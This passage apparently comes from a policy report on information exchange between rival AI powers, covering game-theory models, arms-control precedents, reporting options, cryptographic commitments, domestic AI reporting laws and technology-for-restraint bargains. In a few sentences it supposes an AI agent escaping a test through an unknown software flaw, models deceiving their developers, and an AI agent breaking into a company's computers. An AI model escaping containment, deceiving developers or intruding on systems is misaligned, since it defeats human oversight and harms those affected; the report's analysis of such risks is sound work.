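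When the leader has a 73% chance, no value of the cost C produces an assurance game. Both states race if the cost is below 0.70, and both pause if it is above 1.57. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. With these settings, the assurance game disappears once the leader's chance passes about 64%. Proof of a rival's good intentions is therefore most useful when the states are nearly equal in capability, which is also when disclosing capabilities can be most dangerous.

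When the gap is larger, the obstacle is that the follower doesn't fear disaster enough. Declarations of compute won't change that, but reports of serious accidents might, because they are evidence of how dangerous the technology is. Roussel and colleagues likewise stress that states act on how harmful they believe a disaster would be, and they think this perceived harm is rising.

The model by Roussel and colleagues assumes that both states know the capability gap and agree on the cost of disaster. They suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause more stable, in which case exchanging capability figures could do harm, but they haven't modelled this. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to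 Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also combines the two views in one model. According to Roussel and colleagues, that model accounts for early returns on investment and for states' beliefs about costs and timing.

The dispute is about payoffs. A state is in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks it could win by racing while its rival holds back, and that the prize is worth the risk of disaster. It is in an assurance game if it would prefer that nobody raced but fears being the only one to stop. Governments don't publish these judgements, and the two governments may judge differently. A government that takes loss of control seriously seems more likely to be in an assurance game, but even then it could need anywhere from 11% to 90% confidence that its rival will hold back too.

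Openness can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps writes that a state that commits to transparency may be at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't. She expects resistance from authoritarian states and from any state counting on a temporary edge. She suggests proceeding in small steps that each side can check, which would limit what an honest state loses if the other cheats.

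### When silence looks like weakness

A classic argument, known as unravelling, holds that secrecy should collapse by itself. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller with a good product has a reason to prove its quality, and that buyers will then suspect any seller that stays silent.

The same could happen between states. Suppose a state's capability is equally likely to be at any level from 1 to 5. The state knows its level, can prove it, and wants its rival's estimate to be as high as possible. If the state would stay silent whatever its level, the rival estimates the average, 3.

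| Levels still silent | Rival's estimate of a silent state | Levels that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

States at levels 4 and 5 disclose because the rival underestimates them. The rival then infers that any silent state is at level 3 or lower, so a state at level 3 discloses too, followed by one at level 2. Only a state at level 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the rival can infer its level from its silence. The rival therefore learns every state's level, even though no treaty requires anyone to report.

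The argument fails if strong states have a reason to hide their capabilities. Suppose disclosure leaves a state at level 4 or 5 three points worse off, because its rival copies its methods or attacks its data centres. A state at level 5 then ends up with 2 and one at level 4 with 1, so both do better by staying silent and letting the rival estimate 3. The other states have no reason to disclose either. Silence then no longer suggests weakness, and the rival cannot tell silent weak states from silent strong ones.

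A smaller cost stops the unravelling partway. If disclosure costs every state one point, levels 4 and 5 disclose and the rest stay silent.

Mueller thinks a state may fear attack enough to want to conceal its AI facilities. He notes that openness can make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats of sabotage couldn't deter a state from seeking dominance in AI because they aren't credible. But a leading state could still stay silent just because it believed its rival might attack.

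A rival will infer that a silent state is weak unless the silence could have an innocent explanation. In AI it could, since governments may not hold most of the facts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government has no reliable figure to report. A rival would then estimate a silent state's level at about 2.6, even if states at levels 3 to 5 disclose whenever they can. States at levels 1 and 2 can therefore look stronger than they are by staying silent. A state that refuses to join an exchange can also cite sovereignty or distrust of inspectors.

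If nobody can check the reports, unravelling never starts. Every state would claim to be at level 5, so its rival would ignore the claim and keep estimating level 3.

Even a state that could prove its strength may prefer to leave its rival uncertain before a negotiation. *Arms Races and Arms Control* (Kydd 2000) treats an arms race as part of the bargaining between states that have conflicting aims and are unsure how well the other could keep up. A state less able to keep up has an obvious reason to hide this.

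*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, 2008) explains how states can create uncertainty about their own military strength. In its model, two states arm in secret and then bargain. If one was sure how heavily the other had armed and offered terms good enough to avoid a war, the other could have armed less, saved the money and received the same terms. The first state would foresee this and offer less. The states therefore vary how much they arm so that the rival can't be sure, and this leaves some chance of war. A state that gains from this uncertainty in other disputes would give up some bargaining power by accepting reliable reports on its AI.

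### What rival firms tell each other

Economists have studied a similar problem among firms. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Firm B's cost is 3 per unit. Firm A's is either 0 or 6, with equal probability, and B doesn't know which unless A tells it.

| A's cost | A's profit if B doesn't know | A's profit if B knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.25 | 25 |
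| 6 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Average | 11.25 | 13 |

If B knows that A's cost is low, it produces less and leaves A more of the market, whereas it produces more if it knows the cost is high. Sharing A's cost raises A's average profit from 11.25 to 13 and B's from 9 to 10, so A should agree to share it before learning what it is. But if the cost turns out to be high, A would have earned more by keeping it secret. States may likewise find it easier to agree to exchange information before they know which of them will need to hide something.

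A party can sometimes gain by keeping information secret. Suppose firms A and B can both produce at no cost, and only A knows how large the market is. The price is 6 minus total output if the market is small and 18 minus total output if it is large, and the two are equally likely. A earns 25 on average if it keeps the size of the market secret and 20 if it tells B, because B would also produce more when the market is large.

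Xavier Vives (1984) and Esther Gal-Or (1985) found that firms that compete on quantity do better by keeping their information about demand private. Gal-Or (1986) found that such firms gain by sharing information about their own costs. Vives also showed that firms that compete on price gain by sharing information about demand, because a firm that expects high demand wants its rivals to raise their prices too. Michael Raith (1996) combined many such cases in a general model, in which the benefit of sharing depends on whether the information concerns one firm or the whole market, and on whether a bold move by one firm makes the other bolder or more cautious.

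A state's stock of chips resembles a firm's own costs, while the discovery that a new training method works resembles news about demand, because a rival can use it too. A leader might therefore declare its compute but not its methods. But declaring compute benefits the leader only if the follower responds by competing less, and Stafford and colleagues found that a hostile follower may take more risks instead.

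These results also assume that firms report truthfully and commit to sharing before they learn anything, but in research a firm can often decide whether to share after it has made a discovery. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) studies two firms on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution, which earns it a reward but lets its rival start on the second stage, or it can stay silent and work on the second stage alone. In equilibrium, a firm that goes long enough without a success quits. Firms disclose an early success but withhold a later one, because by then the rival may soon quit.

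When a firm stays silent, its rival is more likely to give up, because the silence suggests that the first stage may be impossible. Suppose both firms start with a 50% belief that the stage is possible, and that if it is, each would take a year on average to solve it. If both would disclose a success immediately and neither has done so after a year, each firm's belief falls to 12%.

In Song and Zhao's model, a firm discloses a first-stage success only if the reward for that stage, multiplied by the rate at which the firm solves it, exceeds the same product for the second stage. A firm can earn such a reward through a patent, but a state that reports an AI breakthrough to its rival gets no such reward unless the agreement provides one. The model predicts that without a reward, nobody would disclose even an early success. The timing of disclosure is less certain. Song and Zhao cite a model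 by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which firms hide a discovery at first and disclose it later, because it becomes more valuable while they wait.

### Understating and overstating

A state that joins an exchange can still lie, and both leader and follower have reasons to understate or overstate their capabilities. A leader may understate its capabilities to hide a breakout or to avoid frightening its rival into an attack. It may overstate them to persuade the follower that competing is hopeless. Mueller advises a leader not to oversell the military potential of advanced AI to an insecure rival. He adds that the American government has less influence here than companies, which have strong incentives to exaggerate because doing so attracts investment.

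A follower overstates its capabilities when it wants to look too strong to coerce, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. It understates them when it wants to avoid provoking new restrictions or to catch up unnoticed. China could have reasons to do both at once, overstating the quality of its models to gain influence and understating how many chips it has to protect its smuggling routes.

A state can also mislead without lying. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability is hard to count and that tests of it are often poor. The follower could truthfully report the test on which it trails by 3% and leave out the simulated network attack on which it is months behind.

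Overstating capabilities is easier to catch than understating them, because the other side can ask for a demonstration. In the example with five levels, a state at level 2 can't demonstrate level 5 abilities, but a state at level 5 can easily pass as level 2 by holding back. To disprove a report that is too low, an inspector has to find undeclared chips or an unreleased model.

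## Choosing what to report without giving away the lead

An inspector who searches a data centre for undeclared chips also sees how the owner guards it, and may find out which military programmes use it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this side effect explains why states so rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive. They point out that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a state can prove its honesty by giving its rival enough access. States often refuse because the same access would help the rival to attack them or build better weapons, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

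### How the trade-off blocks an agreement

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. They find similar results when both can arm. In every round, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ. The first state keeps its promise not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ is the discount factor, S is the value the states save by avoiding conflict, and G is how much better off the first state is with the new weapons than after punishment for cheating. The left side is what it can expect to lose by cheating and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement, because it sets a minimum for τ.

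The security requirement limits how much the monitor may learn:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is the monitor's payoff from a conflict that starts while the other state is open to inspection. N is the other state's payoff once it is armed, and C is its payoff without an agreement. The left side adds up what the two states could get by openly breaking the agreement, and the right side is the total value they share if they keep it.

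Suppose δ is 0.9, so the total is 10. A conflict without inspections would give the monitor 6.5 and the other state 2.5, so S is 1. The other state would get 7.5 if it armed, so G is 5. Arming costs 0.1 a round.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a round | Detection probability the monitor needs | Most that inspections may add to the monitor's 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 86% | 0.11 |

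When arming is twice as likely to succeed, the monitor has to see much more, but the other state can safely show only much less. (This example ignores the slight effect of leaks on how much the monitor has to see.) If no level of access meets both requirements, the states can't reach an agreement, even though both would gain from one.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This would be true even if the states didn't trust each other and the inspections were imperfect. An agreement can also work without any inspections if the monitor's own spies and satellites are good enough.

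The model is about limits on weapons, where information is used to check compliance. In an information exchange, sharing information is what the states have agreed to do, so an honest declaration can endanger the state that makes it, even before any inspection.

### The evidence from arms control

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even without weapons to hide, but senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded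 in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies could count them. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspections. Britain feared that these would expose the weakness of its forces, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The negotiations that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty show how states can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of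 permitted ones. Both governments accepted these checks, although they knew some cheating could go undetected.

These cases make it likely that the trade-off has prevented some agreements, but not that it is the main reason arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman chose three varied settings rather than a random sample. The arms races in those settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

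Others see the main obstacle as political. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously work out how to monitor it. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

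### How severe the trade-off is for AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies and found two properties that affect whether agreements to control them succeed. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armies and industries use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could accept inspections of their reactors. Agreements almost always fail when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, as with cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

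One proposal is for states to agree on behaviour instead of capabilities, because outsiders can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage is done. In an information exchange, accident notices come closest to this approach.

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic mainly because the purpose of AI software is hard to see from outside. Hardware is easier to monitor. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places large clusters of AI chips between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to monitor. Their size and power use make them easier to detect, but one cluster may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and the army. An inspector checking only the size of a training run could also learn how a leading developer organises its work.

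Coe and Vaynman hope that better sensors will ease the trade-off by letting states watch from a distance. Daley thinks better technology can also make it worse. AI that helps a state detect a hidden training run also helps it infer secrets from honest reports. The reporting state will therefore hold more back, which makes its rival less certain and leads it to ask for more. Old reports also become more revealing as the tools for analysing them improve.

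Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. They argue that an agreement to control its development could survive an imperfect balance between transparency and security. This is plausible if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Daley notes that a leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to give warning of its progress, whatever the method of monitoring.

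### Six things a state could report

The table lists items roughly from least to most revealing. The last column assumes a capability gap like the one between the United States and China.

| Item | What the receiver learns | How it could use this against the sender | Whether it can check | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notice | That a system failed, and what harm it did | Embarrass the sender or exploit the same weakness | Only if the harm reaches its territory or becomes public | About equal |
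| Total compute | How much AI the sender can train and run | Tighten export controls, or bargain harder with a weak rival | Partly, from chip sales and power use | Follower |
| Data-centre locations | Where the compute is | Plan spying, sabotage or an attack | Yes for declared sites, but hidden ones are hard to find | Follower |
| Notice of a training run (date and size) | When a stronger model may appear | Speed up its own work, or time an attempt to steal the model | Partly, with access to the data centre's records | Leader |
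| Test results | What unreleased models can do | Learn which goals are within reach | Only with access to the model | Leader |
| Methods | How to build or control a model | Copy them | By trying them | Leader |

An accident notice can reveal how advanced a state's AI is. If an AI agent escapes from a test by using a previously unknown software flaw, a full account would reveal both the flaw and the agent's skill to a rival state. A notice that gave only the time, the harm and the systems at risk would still let the rival protect itself.

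The follower gives up more by reporting its hardware, because it may expose its smuggled chips, while the leader's largest data centres are already easy to find. But either state might leave military sites out of its report. Barnett warns that governments may keep many AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. The other side would then have an accurate but incomplete list, and could not tell how much was missing.

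The leader gives up more when it reports on its models, even if each report contains little information. Daley points out that a series of such reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use, the reports could show when the laboratory's next model was due.

### Areas where rivals could work together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask a similar question about joint research. They judge each area by four risks:

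- it could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
- it could help the rival more than it helps one's own side
- it could expose other secrets that matter to national security
- it could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They apply these criteria to four areas and judge verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be less challenging than shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, and methods for testing AI. They do not rank the areas within each pair.

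Sharing protocols gives away little because they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, states that exchange accident notices would need a common definition of an AI incident anyway. Verification research is also fairly safe to share, because a check can be limited to a claim that the other side has already made. The main risks are that inspectors learn about the hardware or that one side builds a backdoor into the verification tools so that it can pass the check. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

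Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use a shared cluster to build dangerous systems. Sharing testing methods is also risky because evaluators need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and these can improve the rival's model. For example, telling a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built it into some products. Tests for hacking ability can also reveal what a government knows about its own weak points. Testing for false or biased answers carries much less risk.

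The researchers based this ranking on judgement, not measurement. They do not estimate the benefits of cooperation, so a riskier area could still be more worthwhile. They also study research projects, which differ from official declarations. Their reasoning still supports the order in the table, because it puts a common definition of incidents among the easier subjects and dangerous-capability tests among the harder ones.

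### Ways to reveal less

A state can report a range instead of an exact figure. If it declares between 1 and 2 million H100-equivalents, its rival learns roughly how strong it is but can't follow small changes. But a state at the bottom of the range could add almost a million without reporting the increase. A million H100s could perform a training run of about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Ranges therefore need to be narrow enough that growth within them wouldn't matter much.

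The leading state can protect information that goes out of date by reporting it late. If the follower is six months behind, it learns little about what to try next from a test result that arrives six months late. Delay may therefore suit test results, but notices of accidents and training runs serve as warnings, so they have to arrive while the receiver can still respond.

Reporting thresholds keep small projects out of the exchange. A state might report only training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Developers could then split one large run into three of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule has to count related runs together, including runs by different companies.

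Agreements can also begin with coarse reports and require detail only if something looks wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes this approach, called phased disclosure, for domestic rules on AI. Between states, the parties would have to define in advance what counts as suspicious. Otherwise the state receiving the reports could claim suspicion whenever it wanted more information.

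A trusted third party could see the full records and tell the other state only whether the declaration was correct. Coe and Vaynman note that in principle this avoids the trade-off altogether. In practice, each state must believe that the third party is impartial and that the rival's spies can't infiltrate it. A rival's spies did infiltrate the UN inspections in Iraq.

Audits of AI companies offer a partial model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine developers' confidential records and publish their conclusions. It defines four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Two hostile governments would probably need at least that level, since either might help its companies deceive the auditor.

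A cryptographic commitment lets a state fix its account now and reveal it later. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any record into a short string of characters, in effect a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the record, or find a second record with the same fingerprint. The exchange has three steps:

1. The sender combines its record with a long random number, calculates the fingerprint of the two together, and sends only the fingerprint.
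2. If the receiver later has a reason to see the record, the sender reveals both the record and the random number.
3. The receiver repeats the calculation. If the result matches the original fingerprint, the sender has not changed the record.

The random number prevents the receiver from guessing the record. If the fingerprint were made only from a number of chips below 10 million, the receiver's computer could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number in seconds and find the one that matches. With a random number of 256 bits, there are far too many combinations to try.

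Suppose a state has 100 data centres and seals a separate record for each. Its rival may pick ten at random to open. If ten of the 100 records are false, there is a 67% chance that the rival opens at least one of them, while the 90 unopened records stay secret. The rival needs outside evidence, such as an inspection, to recognise a false record. A commitment proves only that the sender has not changed its account, and a state can still seal a lie or leave a data centre off the list.

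The idea comes partly from nuclear arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) refers to earlier proposals for treaty declarations that states would seal and open in stages. For AI, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies fingerprints to the data entering and leaving a cluster, as raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster.

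Daley adds a general requirement that he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on through the agreed channels. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he stresses that nobody has shown this works against a hostile state.

A cautious exchange could combine several of these approaches. States would send accident notices at once with little technical detail, declare total compute in ranges, seal the list of data centres, and give notice only of large training runs. A third party could report whether a model had passed an agreed danger level without releasing its scores. States would not share their methods, except for safety techniques they would be glad to see a rival use.

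### What governments can find out at home

A government can reliably report only what its own developers have to tell it, and the EU requires the most. Under its AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. The developer must also record the compute used, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. A separate energy rule requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report the centres' location and power use.

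The AI Act covers American and Chinese models offered in Europe, so the Commission may hold information about both rivals' models. But it has to protect companies' trade secrets, so it couldn't simply pass their files on.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California may forward incident reports to the federal government. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

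President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs and safety test results, and owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order gave the US government a legal basis for collecting most of the items in the table until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, the government has relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers, though export licences still give it some records of chips sold abroad.

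China's rules focus on services offered to the public and on network security. Developers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious network incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. China has no public equivalent of the EU's notification requirement for large training runs. Its government may be able to get more information from a company by asking, but outsiders can't tell how complete it would be.

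| Item | EU | California | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notice | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes, for critical safety incidents | Voluntary reports, and any that California forwards | Network incidents |
| Total compute | Power use only | No | No, only some export records | No general public duty |
| Data-centre locations | Yes, above 500 kilowatts | No | No general duty | Probably, through planning and energy approvals |
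| Notice of a training run | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Test results | Yes, for the most capable models | Summaries | From companies that agree to tests | Mainly tests of content and security |
| Methods | Some, in technical files | Published safety frameworks | Voluntary only | Some, in algorithm filings |

California and China both require companies to report some accidents, but their rules differ. California's mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, while China's mainly covers damage to networks and data. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might have no legal duty to tell either California or the US federal government.

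## Evening out the bargain between the stronger and the weaker state

An exchange can be worthwhile overall and still leave one state worse off. Suppose an honest count of the follower's chips is worth 6 to the leader but leaves the follower worse off by 2, because it exposes smuggling routes. The follower refuses, and the two states miss a combined gain of 4. The leader can fix this with a side payment of T, so that it gains 6 − T and the follower gains T − 2. Any payment between 2 and 6 makes both willing to join, provided someone can enforce it.

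No court can force a government to pay its rival, so the leader can refuse to pay once the follower has reported. If the leader pays first, the follower can keep the money without reporting. Trading in small steps reduces the problem. Suppose the states exchange a payment T for a report every quarter and stop for good if either cheats. The leader then stays honest if the discount factor δ is at least T/6, and the follower does if δ is at least 2/T.

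| Discount factor δ | Payments that keep both honest |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 to 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 to 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| 0.5 | none |

Almost the whole range between 2 and 6 disappears at 0.6, the upper limit in the earlier example of a political breakdown. Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile in themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same test to a pause in AI development.

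### When the payment is technology

Money may not persuade a follower with a large economy. It is more likely to want chips or models, and the leader loses more than their price by handing them over because its lead also shrinks. Suppose the leader loses 1.5 for each unit of technology the follower receives. The follower still needs at least 2 units, but the leader can now give at most 4. If the leader loses more than 3 per unit, there is no deal, because giving even 2 units would outweigh the 6 it gains.

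If the leader shares technology in exchange for honest reports, it could also make the race more dangerous by narrowing the gap between the two states. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that competitors in a decisive race have the strongest reasons to cut corners when they are nearly equal.

Some leading states might let their lead shrink even without a deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can develop AI. Once the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is high enough, the leading firm advances to a chosen distance beyond safety research, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, both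 firms race.

In this model, pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is an argument for sharing information about unreleased AI systems, though that is the information the leader least wants to reveal.

### The nuclear bargain

The best-known trade of technology for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses the treaty as the model for a deal on AI. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps states run them safely.

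By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and two articles of the final treaty make the bargain explicit. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

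Nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Scholars disagree about how much of this gap the bargain explains. The historian Dane Swango argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with states outside the treaty. Some studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Security guarantees from nuclear-armed allies also mattered. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a continuing debate over whether the regime has done more harm than good.

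The offer of technology seems to have helped bring states into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons's finding that some states joined because most major suppliers began to require membership after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. The evidence that technology kept states from building weapons is weaker.

### Whether the bargain would work for AI

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the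 deal, they go back to racing.

In one example, each discovery is worth 0.9 a period. Sharing one moves 0.45 a period from the leader to the follower. The follower also saves its research cost of 1 a period, and each state avoids an expected loss of 0.25 a period from accidents in the follower's research. Whether they agree depends on the gap:

| Gap, in discoveries | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
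| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share |

A follower that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share information. Higher stakes can make a deal easier because the leader is more afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 per period to 1, the leader wouldn't share, whatever the size of the gap.

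A deal also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without payment. If they are worth too much, no gap between the states allows a deal, because both prefer to keep researching whatever happens in the race. AI is probably closer to the second case, since it is already useful to armies and across the economy, and this is a serious obstacle to copying the nuclear bargain.

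Paying the follower in cash can fail for a different reason. The follower stops researching and receives no technology, so it falls further behind. Suppose it can no longer compete once it is ten discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at that point, so the follower would quit the deal at nine. Foreseeing this, the leader would stop paying at eight, and the same reasoning rules out the deal from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race. Cash fails in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. For other parameter values in the model, cash works and sharing technology doesn't.

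The bargain can survive some cheating. Stafford and Trager model a follower that can research in secret unless an accident exposes it. A deal is still possible in some cases, for instance when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very harmful. They also model a leader that can hide its discoveries and, under the deal, hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because the follower can't tell whether the leader has found nothing new or is cheating.

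Applying the model to AI raises two further problems. First, a general AI model may be both the peaceful technology the leader offers and the dangerous one the follower is supposed to give up, whereas nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons are separate technologies that use related knowledge. Second, the follower may already have what the leader is offering, if Chinese developers have gained as much from distillation as the Institute for Progress estimates.

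*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise expects incentives to depend heavily on the gap, and assumes the United States is about seven months ahead. Stafford and Trager's model measures the gap in discoveries rather than months, so it can't show whether a seven-month lead is too small, too large or about right.

The follower gives up less in an information exchange than in this bargain, because it can keep developing AI. The leader could therefore offer less in return. But the follower also has a weaker threat, since it would harm the leader less by stopping its reports than by resuming a race.

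### Proposals for sharing the benefits

Newer proposals mostly concern sharing the benefits of AI rather than the knowledge behind it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three approaches: sharing resources such as computing power and data, giving access to AI systems, and passing on part of the profits or tax revenue. Governments could tie these benefits to compliance with safety rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that states coordinate the management of compute, data, algorithms and chips, and help developing countries build their own capacity.

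Much of this work is about poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues count both the United States and China among the states that would share benefits, so their proposals offer little guidance on what the United States could give China. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, by contrast, suggests that the United States could give rivals specialised AI for defence if they credibly agreed to stop some high-risk development and not to steal American models. It distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. China might not give up an advanced AI programme for benefits alone, because the United States could later break its word and keep the more powerful technology.

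The main options for a leader differ in how much they narrow the gap and how easily the leader can take them back:

| Offer | Effect on the gap | Whether the leader can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Small, unless the follower spends it on AI | Only future payments |
| Monitored access to an older model | Small, though the follower may train on its outputs | Yes, at once |
| Specialised AI for defence | Probably small | Yes for remote access, no for copies |
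| Rented compute | Large while it lasts | Yes, at once |
| Chips | Large | Only future deliveries |
| A say in how the leader tests or releases its AI | None directly | Yes, but at some political cost |

An offer of access that is easy to withdraw is safe for the leader but gives the follower little reason to make lasting concessions. This is less of a problem when the follower's concession is to provide quarterly reports, because it can stop reporting as soon as the leader cuts off access.

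Dennis and colleagues list five objections to benefit-sharing: markets might spread the benefits anyway; governments and companies may have interests too far apart to agree; wider access could put dangerous abilities in more hands or make competition fiercer; leading states may refuse to share anything that conflicts with their other aims; and leading states may use the benefits to pressure the states that receive them. The last two seem the most serious in a deal between rivals. If the Chinese government came to rely on American models, for example, the United States would gain a new way to pressure it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also stress that US–Chinese rivalry shapes how AI's benefits spread.

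### Promising restraint

A leader can also promise limits on how it would use its lead, which would lower enmity without giving away any technology.

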